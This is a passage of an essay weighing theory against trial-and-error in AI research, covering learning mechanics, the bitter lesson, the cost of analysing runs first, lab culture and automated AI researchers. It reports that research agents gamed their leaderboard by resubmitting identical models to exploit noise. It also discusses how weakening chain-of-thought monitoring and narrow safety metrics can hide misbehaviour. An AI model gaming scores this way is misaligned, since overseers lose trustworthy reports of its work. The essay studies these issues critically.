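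The comparison between steamboats and machine learning was weak in 2017, since the failures Rahimi described wasted some researchers' time and hurt nobody. It is stronger for systems that can harm people who, like most steamboat passengers, had no part in building them.

### Learning mechanics

More than eight years after the speech, Simon and colleagues concede much of Rahimi's complaint but argue that a theory is now emerging. They call it "learning mechanics" because it describes how gradients move a network's parameters, much as mechanics describes how forces move objects. It is meant to predict overall quantities such as the loss, just as physicists predict the temperature of a gas without following every molecule. Deep learning theorists also have an advantage over most physicists because they know the update rule exactly and can record every number in the network.

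Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. In a two-layer network whose units only add and multiply by weights, the learned strength a of a pattern can follow da/dt = 2a(s − a), where s is the pattern's strength in the data and t is suitably scaled time. Learning starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at s. A pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler patterns first.
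- Networks become easier to describe as they approach infinite size. Studying this limit revealed two styles of training, which also occur in small networks. When researchers multiplied the output of a network with 200 hidden units by 30, its weights barely moved even though its loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the features of the task.
- Simple formulas describe some measurements, such as the scaling laws and the tendency of the curvature to hover near 2/η.
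- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters. μP is the best-known case. Another rule concerns the batch size, the number of examples in each step: if an engineer doubles both it and the learning rate, and halves the number of steps, plain gradient descent follows nearly the same path.
- Different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

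This evidence is uneven. The simple formulas and the similarities between networks are mostly regularities that still need an explanation. Whether two networks look alike inside also depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. The exact solutions do explain how networks behave, but only networks much simpler than the ones people use. The work on hyperparameters has had the clearest effect on practice.

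*Quick paper review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained results that people already knew, with hyperparameter scaling as the notable exception. The reviewer adds that engineers could have found even the scaling rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. In the comments, the reviewer says that toy models of how networks pack many features into few units have been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading laboratory uses tools derived from them. This view supports Rahimi's case for simple experiments.

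Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that theorists have already been trying for decades. They reply that researchers have only recently had large, successful networks to study, that many more people now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. This is a reason to keep trying, but it gives little reason to expect success. They have a better answer to the objection that language models are too complicated for theory. They argue that a theory of one part can be useful without explaining the whole, and μP supports this.

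Others object that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to capture a model's behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained models to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. The comparison is sensible, but it means that someone worried about a model's goals shouldn't expect an answer from learning mechanics soon. Some critics want a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both.

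The remaining objection is that AI will understand itself before we do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that AI probably won't solve deep learning theory suddenly and on its own, and that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can understand. The reviewer in *Quick paper review* considers this their weakest response, mainly because of doubts that current theory is useful. Their forecast about AI also looks much less certain since the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Their point about oversight is the strongest, because even if an AI produces the theory, people will still need to test it, and they can do that only if it makes predictions they can understand.

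### Predicting a slope from the text

An engineer who has fitted a curve to ten training runs can use it to predict an eleventh if nothing important changes, but the curve doesn't show which changes are important. A mechanistic prediction includes an explanation of why the curve has its shape, and therefore of when the shape should change.

Cagnetta and colleagues provide a good example in their calculation of how quickly loss falls with more data. Suppose the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation is stronger than the noise, so the furthest useful distance is

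n* ≈ P^(1/(2β))

They also measured how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within its reach, the part of the loss that more data can remove should shrink as

(n*)^(−γ) ≈ P^(−γ/(2β))

For a collection of children's stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should let the model look back about 3.7 times as far and cut the removable loss by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The slopes of the training curves matched both predictions within the margins of error over most of the range tested.

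The theory also predicts where a fitted line should fail. Once n* approaches the longest context the model can read, more training text should help less. In the Wikipedia articles, correlations follow a different pattern beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the slope may change when the dataset is large enough for the model to use longer contexts. Extending the line alone would not predict these changes.

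The prediction still depended partly on training. Counting every possible context is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several other kinds of model gave consistent values, which makes it more plausible that γ is a property of the text. The experiments tested the theory only at distances of a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models can process more than 100,000. A stronger test would be to publish the predicted exponent for a new, much larger dataset before anyone trains on it.

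Whether a theory can predict the exponent matters more than the exponent's exact value. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a post by a researcher sympathetic to the programme, points out that the exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm, so a theory that gets it right has probably identified what matters. A theory could match one exponent by luck, but it is less likely to match different exponents on two datasets that way.

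### Ideas before benchmark scores

Diaz-Rodriguez wants the field to reward this kind of work. The position paper argues that the main product of machine learning research should be an idea about how a system works, rather than a benchmark score or a theorem. A researcher would derive a "signature" from the idea, something that should be visible in a real model if the idea is right, and then design an experiment to look for it. The experiment should include a control in which the signature should be absent.

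In the paper's invented example, a theorist studies a single attention layer and concludes that language models should stick closer to the topic of a prompt as the prompt gets longer. The theorist then gives several models prompts of 10 to 200 tokens and measures how similar their replies are to the prompts. If similarity doesn't rise with length, the idea is wrong. An older kind of network without attention serves as the control. The experiment doesn't need a leading model or much compute, so a small university group could run it.

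Benchmarks have advantages that Diaz-Rodriguez's proposal could lose. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that benchmarks let researchers do whatever they like with the training data but evaluate every model on the same separate test. AlexNet's result on such a test convinced people who didn't share its inventors' ideas. A researcher who designs a special test for a favourite idea can, even unintentionally, design one that the idea will pass. Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges this risk but replies that clear signatures and controls can make such tests just as rigorous as benchmarks.

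The invented example makes that reply less convincing, because its prediction is only that similarity will generally increase, with dips allowed. Longer prompts also give any competent model more information about the topic, and the older network might fail to show the increase because it writes worse text. Cagnetta and colleagues made a riskier prediction about the children's stories, since a measured exponent of 0.25 would have been strong evidence against their theory.

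## From a rule about building agents to a rule about doing research

Cagnetta and colleagues had to analyse how a model learns before they could calculate the slope of its training curve. Some people treat the bitter lesson as a reason not to bother with such work. To get there from Sutton's essay, they have to move from one claim to another:

- Claim A: don't build your own knowledge of a domain into the agent.
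- Claim B: don't rely on analysis to decide what to train, or whether it is safe.

Sutton argues for A. B is the experiment-first norm, applied to safety as well as to performance.

A team can follow A and reject B. For example, it might train a Go program entirely by self-play, with no human games or hand-written strategy, but use μP to choose the learning rate and, before connecting the program to the internet, list what it could damage. None of that analysis goes into the program. A chess programmer can also reject A and follow B, by writing rules by hand and keeping each one only if the program wins more test games with it.

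Sutton argues against building knowledge into a system because it makes the system worse at using additional computation. That reason doesn't support preferring experiment to theory in research, because a researcher's calculations about a training run aren't part of the system. Wrong calculations do harm only by leading the researcher to a bad choice, and a misread experiment can do the same.

### How people get from A to B

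Near the end of the essay, Sutton writes that an agent's methods must be able to find good approximations to a complicated world, but that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". He means approximations inside the agent, such as the way it represents space or objects, and he leaves researchers to come up with the methods that find them. A reader who overlooks this can apply the sentence to research itself and conclude that, because good training methods are also hard to find, experiments should find them instead of human reasoning. This misreading is easy to make because researchers do search for methods, and "not by us" sounds like a rejection of human judgement in general.

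The stretched reading now applies literally to AI agents that do research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe agents that propose ideas, run experiments and try again. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. Anthropic reports that after 800 hours of combined work, they scored 0.97, where 1 means matching a model trained on the correct answers. The work cost about $18,000.

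Few people state the step from A to B outright. In the ICLR Blogposts essay, Rogers mentions that some readers think the lesson defines the researcher's role, either as designing the best way to use computation or as defining problems and evaluating solutions. Defining a problem well takes a lot of analysis, so even these readers don't have to accept B.

The nearest statements about safety come from AI companies, which don't cite Sutton for them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* includes the principle of "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Iterative deployment means releasing a series of models and using what happens to make the next one safer. The word "just" leaves room for theory, and OpenAI promises to start work on some risks before they fully materialise. Anthropic gives a fuller defence in *Core views on AI safety* (2023),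 where it expected that people reasoning "from the armchair alone" would worry about problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closer to connecting the two claims in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He recalls that around 2017 OpenAI became convinced that computing power drives progress, and increasingly organised its research around a few very scalable directions. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. He calls large training runs experiments that sometimes surprise the company, and thinks a satisfactory theory of generalisation is unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He therefore accepts most of the case against theory, but he doesn't accept that laboratories should run their experiments first and analyse them later. He concludes that scaling must go no further than confidence in safety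 allows, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

B is therefore better understood as an implicit norm than as a position with declared defenders. Anyone who did want to derive it from A would need some further premises:

1. Researchers understand training about as badly as they once understood chess or speech.
2. Research works like search inside an agent, so trying many things and keeping the best beats thinking about them, increasingly so as computation gets cheaper.
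3. When a trial goes wrong, researchers notice and can recover.

The premise about understanding is true of only some questions. In Nielsen's notes, Rezende suggests restricting the bitter lesson to domains where knowledge is weak, and that restriction makes sense for research too. Engineers know a fair amount about how the best learning rate changes with width, but much less about which goals a model will end up with.

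### The case for trying things first

The strongest case for B starts with the theorists' record. Their best-known objections to neural networks, about perceptrons, local minima and overfitting, failed. But these are a few famous cases, and people remember them because the theorists were wrong.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. For 45 pairs about language models, five researchers who knew the topic each spent about nine minutes on a pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the score to just 60%. People often chose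 wrongly when the more mathematically complex idea was the one that didn't work.

With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also unusually hard, and someone had already thought both ideas in each pair were worth trying. The result is still a strong reason for a research manager not to cancel experiments on a hunch.

But the outcomes were somewhat predictable. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up related papers. It then chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer cases, and in 64.4% of the 45 that the experts had judged. When they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell back to about 48%. They suspect that the reasoning they trained it on was often unsound. This result supports forecasting from past experiments but not forecasting from a mechanism.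 *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, published a year later, takes the same approach and describes such outcomes as "very hard to predict".

The theorists' record is also thin because they often leave their predictions unstated. Diaz-Rodriguez points out that theorists often don't spell out what their results imply we should observe in real, finite networks. A theorem about infinitely wide networks may be correct without giving anyone a prediction to check.

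Experiments are often cheap and decisive, and search by experiment has even worked on some problems in AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap through repeated testing, while the people closed 20%. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

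This is good evidence for the premise that research can work like search. Eight hours is very little time for a person to invent and test a training method, though, so it isn't a clean comparison of experiment with analysis. The agents also had a great advantage that is missing in most safety problems, because public benchmarks already measured the failures the agents were trying to fix.

A more general argument treats the research community as a search process. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists studying an artificial world made of clusters of points. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network that compressed and reconstructed the observations. Some scientists chose new observations close to ones their theory explained well, others chose observations where it did badly or where two theories disagreed,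 and others chose at random. Across about 9,000 simulations, the scientists who chose at random developed the most accurate theories.

The scientists who tried to confirm their theories did worst, although their theories fitted their own data best. They had collected observations that were easy to explain, so they seemed to be succeeding. Trying to refute a theory worked better than trying to confirm it but worse than choosing observations at random, even when there were few of them.

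This is a striking warning about theory, but AI companies don't choose their experiments at random. A company that makes its next model a larger version of its last success is much more like the scientists who stayed near observations they could already explain. In the simulation, every observation also takes the same resources and is harmless, so choosing at random is safe. Dubova and colleagues tested how to learn about a world, and their result doesn't help a laboratory decide which parts of the world to avoid.

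### When trial and error works

Trial-and-error search requires a reliable score, a limit on the harm each trial can do, and failures that people can detect soon enough to respond. Chess programs meet these conditions, and so do most learning-rate tests, where the worst outcome is usually a wasted run.

Scores can mislead even when no danger is involved. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) calls the bitter lesson a "Stable Regime theorem", by which he means it holds where the rules stay fixed and data is plentiful. He argues that simple models based on expert knowledge are more robust in medicine and finance. In one of his tests, a neural network learned to predict which intensive-care patients would die. It scored 0.954 on its training data, where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.760 on patients from later years. The score of a simple model using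 measurements chosen by experts stayed between 0.716 and 0.739.

Lukas counts this as a win for the simple model because its score changed less. A hospital might reasonably disagree, since even the network's worst later score, 0.740, was slightly higher than any the simple model achieved. Some of the drop in the network's score may also be due to ordinary memorisation of the training data. The example is therefore weak evidence against A, but better evidence that an experiment's score can greatly overstate how well a system will work later, and that predicting when this will happen requires thinking about how conditions will change.

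Measurements of safety have similar problems. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They usually measure it as a single rate of bad answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that this rate depends on which judge scores the answers, the threshold for a bad answer and the choice of prompts. The rate can be low even when one kind of behaviour has changed a lot. Agents that search for the training method with the lowest rate could therefore find one that merely shifts the bad behaviour to areas the test doesn't cover.

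The harm a failed experiment can do matters most when it is irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that trial-and-error algorithms rely on the assumption that catastrophe is impossible. These algorithms are usually designed to make the average loss per step shrink towards zero, and a learner can achieve that while still being almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

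Suppose a learner's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1/2 on its first step, 1/3 on its second, and 1/(t + 1) on step t. Its chance of getting through T steps safely is

(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

By step 99 the danger per step has fallen to 1%, and the average over all steps is about 4% and still falling. The learner has only a 1% chance of having come this far without a catastrophe, even though it is doing well by that average.

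Plaut and colleagues therefore judge a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe, and let it ask a mentor what to do. They prove that in general, a learner that asks less and less often is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor follows a policy of a kind that can be learned when there is no catastrophic risk, the learner can do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the learner act normally in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones.

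Both results assume that advice that works in one situation works nearly as well in a similar one. Applying them to a laboratory is only an analogy, but B depends on the same analogy between an agent's search and a researcher's. A laboratory about to train a much more capable model has no mentor who has already handled such a model safely, and it may not know how similar the new model will be to the old one. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that large models differ in kind from smaller ones, sometimes through sudden changes nobody predicted. That was its reason for experimenting on large models, but it is also a reason to doubt that a safe run at one size shows the next size will be safe.

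Learning from use also requires that people can detect failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access and improved its safeguards. Learning from use succeeded here, but it depended on the use being limited and monitored. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and he reports that the company can rely on this less and less as models improve. Anthropic likewise warned that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

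The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that while AI improves exponentially, anyone who waits for visible harm before responding will respond too late. If each generation of models can do ten times the damage of the last, a precaution sized for the harm already seen will be ten times too small for the next generation.

### Predicting performance and predicting hazards

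Even if the theorists' record is as bad as B's defenders say, it is mostly a record of predicting performance, which is a different task from predicting hazards. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had to decide which of two reasonable methods would score higher. An analyst looking for hazards only has to include the real hazard on a list of any length. Someone who does no better than chance at ranking training methods might still notice that an agent has a password it doesn't need.

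This doesn't show that people are good at predicting hazards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts, for example, that researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Anthropic thought that predicting the safety of future systems was probably even harder than predicting the behaviour of near-term ones. It therefore chose to keep assuming that the situation might be very dangerous until there was enough evidence otherwise. Doubt about our predictions is a reason to distrust a prediction that a run will be safe as well as one that it won't.

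Analysts can also base a prediction on earlier observations, without running the dangerous experiment. *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, cites the large animals that died out around the time humans reached their regions. The essay treats these extinctions as evidence that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones, and argues that scientists aren't obliged to run an experiment they expect to be fatal just to confirm that it is. The analogy between AI and early humans is loose, but the general point is sound.

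### Run first or analyse first?

A simple calculation shows why the same person might sensibly run one experiment at once and insist on analysing another. Suppose analysis costs 1 unit, a run has a 1% chance of a serious fault, and analysis catches 30% of such faults in time to prevent them. The expected saving from analysis is

0.01 × 0.30 × (cost of a fault)

If a fault costs 10 units, perhaps because the team has to repeat the run, analysis has an expected saving of 0.03 units but costs 1, so the team should run first. Even analysis that caught every fault would save only 0.1 units on average. If a fault costs 10,000 units, the expected saving is 30, and the team should analyse first. The two options break even when a fault costs about 333 units.

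When a fault costs 10,000 units, analysis saves more than it costs if it catches just over 1% of faults. Even an analyst who catches only 5% of faults would save five times what the analysis costs.

False alarms make the case for analysis weaker. Let p be the chance of a fault, r the share of faults that analysis catches, F the cost of a fault and c the cost of analysis. Let f be the chance that analysis raises an alarm about a sound run, and d the cost of the resulting delay. Analysis is worthwhile if

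prF > c + (1 − p)fd

Suppose the analysts wrongly object to 20% of sound runs, and each objection causes a delay equivalent to a loss of 50 units. The average loss from false alarms is then 0.99 × 0.20 × 50 = 9.9 units. The table gives the net benefit of analysis when a fault causes a loss of 10,000 units.

| Share of faults caught | Expected saving | Net benefit with no false alarms | Net benefit with false alarms |
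|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0 | −9.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | −0.9 |
| 30% | 30 | 29 | 19.1 |
| 60% | 60 | 59 | 49.1 |

At a catch rate of 30%, analysis is still worth doing. But only about 1.5% of the alarms would be genuine, and a team that had dealt with dozens of false ones might start ignoring them all. If each delay set the team back 200 units instead of 50, the loss from false alarms would be 39.6 units, and the team would do better to run first. So B's defenders are right to care about the analysts' record, including how often they raise false alarms.

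A third option is a small trial in a contained setting. Suppose the trial costs 5 units, harms nobody, catches 60% of faults and raises no false alarms. Its net benefit is 55, compared with 29 for analysis alone. If analysis catches 30% of the faults the trial misses, doing both catches 72% of all faults and has a net benefit of 66. But if analysis finds only faults the trial would catch anyway, adding it costs 1 unit and brings no benefit. Analysis is most valuable for faults that don't appear in small trials, such as those that depend on a model's full ability or on access to real systems.

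These numbers are a poor way to settle an argument, because nobody knows them and anyone can make analysis look better by imagining a large enough disaster. But a team that runs first also relies on an estimate, since it has to judge before the run that a fault would do little harm or is very unlikely. B therefore can't be followed without exception, because someone has to work out which runs are safe to learn from.

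Much of the dispute between OpenAI and its critics is about these estimates. OpenAI expects systems to become more useful gradually, so that it can learn from each release and manage the mistakes. The MIRI essay argues that one of those mistakes could kill everyone, and that a company that admits it can't rule this out has the burden of proving otherwise. Someone who accepts OpenAI's estimate will want more deployment, while someone who accepts the essay's will want none until the analysis is much better. A better record of predicting benchmark scores wouldn't change either person's mind.

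The result also depends on whose losses the team counts. Rogers gives the example of a company that lets its customer service chatbot learn from real customers, who are harmed by its errors. Suppose a fault causes 10,000 units of loss, of which the company bears 200. Analysis would save the company 0.01 × 0.30 × 200 = 0.6 units, less than the 1 unit it takes to do, so the company will run the chatbot first. If it counted everyone's losses, analysis would save 30 units.

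## The standing of engineers and theorists in frontier laboratories

Whether a laboratory analyses a run before starting it depends partly on whose advice its managers take. Many people believe that at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, those who build and run experiments outrank those who work on theory. That is plausible, but much of the public evidence for it comes from the companies' own recruitment material.

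### Job titles, interviews and pay

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Join the team making AI safe* stated that the old boundary between engineering and research "has dissolved with the advent of large models". Engineers and researchers shared the title "Member of Technical Staff", and all of the company's papers had engineers among their authors. But Anthropic also acknowledged that its candidates were still "strongly bimodal" in their engineering and research experience, and that it had designed its interviews around this.

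By November 2026 Anthropic had replaced that page with *Shape how AI meets the world*, which keeps the point about authorship but no longer mentions the shared title. The new page advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have as much input into the company's direction as anyone else. Interviews for technical jobs use live coding tools. Anthropic lists "an empirical approach to problems" among its values, along with caring about the size of its impact rather than the sophistication of its methods.

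This suggests that engineers have high standing at Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about theorists, whom neither page mentions. A company could merge its engineers with its experimental researchers and still listen carefully to a few theorists. The coding interview is stronger evidence, since a theorist who can't program probably won't pass it, though Anthropic asks only for basic syntax and standard libraries. Companies also have a reason to flatter engineers, whom they compete to hire.

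Job titles are a poor guide to standing. Anthropic's *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team* advertises a job in a department called "AI Research & Engineering", but refresh.cv's *Anthropic open jobs*, an archive of the company's adverts, lists research scientists and software engineers separately. OpenAI has used "Member of Technical Staff", while Google DeepMind and Meta have long distinguished research scientists from research engineers. All four companies train very large models, so the titles don't seem to make much difference.

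Advertised pay is even weaker evidence of standing. *Open roles at Anthropic*, a copy of the company's adverts on the job board Mediabistro, lists $320,000 to $405,000 for a staff software engineer, $320,000 to $400,000 for a marketing team lead, and $380,000 to $450,000 for a salesperson for healthcare customers. Jobera, another job board, lists up to $485,000 for an engineer who helps run models in the cloud. The salesperson's range is higher than the staff software engineer's, which suggests that salary doesn't measure intellectual standing. None of these adverts is for a theorist, so they don't show whether engineers are paid more than theorists.

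Contribution lists are a little better because they describe work that people did. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI credited separate leaders for supercomputing, infrastructure, throughput and hardware correctness. The list shows how much engineering a large training run needs, but not whose view would have prevailed in a disagreement about what to train. Jakub Pachocki, the overall lead on that part of the project, has a doctorate in theoretical computer science.

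### Why running experiments brings influence

People who run experiments would probably gain influence even if no manager looked down on theory. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, and engineers have to keep those chips working together. Even for SmolLM3, Hugging Face's small model, a restart and debugging used a sixth as much chip time as the main run. When an engineer prevents a failure like that, managers can measure the chip time saved.

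Chips are also scarce, so laboratories have to ration them, and early results are an obvious basis for doing so. Suppose two people each ask for 1,000 chips for a month. One has results from three small models that keep improving with size, while the other has an argument that a different method would work better at scale but can't test it without the chips. Most managers would choose the person with results, who could then use the chips to produce more results and support the next request. Pachocki recalls OpenAI organising its research around a few very scalable directions, which fits this pattern, but he doesn't describe how the company divides its chips. Records of who asked for compute and who got it would be far better evidence than any hiring page.

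Secrecy may affect theorists' standing too, since university theorists build their reputations by publishing. In a company that keeps its methods secret, colleagues can still see that a model trained faster, but outsiders can't see the theorem behind it. Secrecy also makes theorists' influence harder to measure. For example, outsiders can't tell how much theory went into Meta's internal technique MetaP.

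Some people with theoretical training have done very well in these companies. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, came from theoretical physics and later co-founded Anthropic. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The mathematician Levent Alpöge works at Anthropic and Sébastien Bubeck at OpenAI, according to *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), a series of forum posts. Several laboratories also have interpretability groups, which study the mechanisms inside trained models.

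These examples show that laboratories have some use for theorists, and they are consistent with theorists advancing by doing experiments. Kaplan and McCandlish became influential in AI by fitting curves to training runs. Interpretability groups mostly experiment on trained models, and a mathematician hired to help AI prove theorems may never work on a theory of deep learning. So at Anthropic, at least, the ability to build and run experiments seems close to a requirement for technical influence. It is unclear whether theorists rank lower at any of the four companies.

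### When AI runs the experiments

That ability is becoming easier to obtain. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built run experiments from start to finish. For each alignment failure, such as deception, four agents first survey the literature. Five other agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then spend up to 48 hours proposing methods and testing each one by training a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They share results on a forum and a leaderboard.

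Each method gets a score on three to five benchmarks, where 1 is perfect. For one benchmark, the share of the safety gap that a method closes is

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 5% on a third, it scores (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05)^(1/3) ≈ 0.32, although the ordinary average is 0.55. A method scores zero if it makes no progress on one of the benchmarks or clearly damages the model's general abilities.

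Before each training run, the agent has to write a short paper without results. The paper explains the method and the reason for trying it, cites at least five earlier works, and gives the loss, the data and the settings. The system then freezes the text so the agent can't change its reason after seeing the score. This falls short of pre-registration because the paper doesn't have to predict a score. Still, the paper contains more analysis than many human researchers write down before a 30-minute run, and an agent can write it in minutes.

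The agents' victory over the 28 experienced researchers is less one-sided than it sounds. The researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures and couldn't test or revise them. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had measurement noise with a standard deviation of three points, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was. The scoring also disadvantages anyone who can't test their ideas, since failing to improve a single benchmark cancels the gains on the others. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

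The difference in cost is easier to interpret than the difference in scores. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips. A researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

Making experiments easier to run also makes cheating easier. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model so that noise might raise its score, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

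### Choosing what to run

If machines can run the experiments, choosing them may become the scarcer skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that skill on eight AI research problems. Models and human experts chose which experiments to run and described them to the same coding agent, which wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. Each model or expert had up to 40 hours of chip time per problem.

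The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The comparison included 24 experts, with at least two attempting each problem. On small problems with a clear score, choosing the next experiment is therefore no longer a scarce human skill.

The models did have weaknesses. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Another model, Opus 5.0, was about half as efficient when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

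They also had Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments. It then often wrote down numerical predictions before the results came in, along with the conditions under which it would stop a run early. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, while the cost rose by 53%. The interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may not be real. If it is, a laboratory short of chips has a practical reason to do more analysis before running experiments.

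Choosing which problem to work on is harder to test because there is no score to check the choice against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. The researchers rated research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues then asked models which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researchers had preferred. Fable 5 got 60% right, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The other models tested did worse, some scoring below 50%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

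With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so these results can't be used to rank the models. They do suggest that a model can be a very capable agent without this kind of judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models could form a considered opinion, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models had few tokens and no web search.

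The human figure also overstates how much researchers agree. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The estimate reached 77% after Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements and pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at picking which of two ideas had worked. When a model disagrees with the experts in *TASTE*, the model may have poor judgement or the experts may be wrong.

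*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six AI models the literature up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with papers from 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, marked the AI ones down most on their chance of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models probably hadn't found opportunities that researchers had missed. But the reviewers were also guessing, since nobody had carried out the proposals.

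Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, call judging an idea before spending compute on it a "fundamental bottleneck" for AI researchers. How much this matters depends on the size of the experiment. Trying 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or about $190 at $2.50 an hour, so a laboratory can test them all and hardly needs to judge them first. Trying 150 methods in runs the size of SmolLM3's would take 41 million chip-hours and cost about $100 million, and SmolLM3 is a small model. At that scale a laboratory has to choose which methods to try, and people who choose well should gain influence. They needn't be theorists, though, since the model that beat Wen and colleagues' experts did so by learning from the results of earlier experiments.

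## Forecasting a model's capabilities before it is trained

A laboratory that can't try every idea at full size can check its judgement by writing down what it expects from a large run before starting it. A capability forecast is an estimate of what a model will be able to do, made before anyone knows the result. Pre-registration means recording the forecast in advance, along with how it will be scored. This fits the preference for experiment over theory because the run still settles the question, but it also commits the team to an expectation that the result can contradict. The expectation may come from a fitted curve, an account of the mechanism or a hunch, and after enough runs the team can see which of these predicts best.

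### What to record

Suppose a team wants to forecast how well its next model will write short programs. A useful record might contain:

- Task: the share of 150 named programming problems that the model solves
- Prompting and tools: no worked examples, no internet access, one attempt per problem
- Forecast: 62%, with an 80% chance that the result falls between 55% and 68%
- Date: the day before training starts, in a log that nobody can alter later
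- Scoring rule: the interval score below

For an 80% interval from l to u, a standard score is

(u − l) + 10 × (distance by which the result misses the interval)

and lower is better. The interval in the example scores 13 if the result falls inside it and 53 if the result is 72%. A team that predicts "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong, but it always scores 100.

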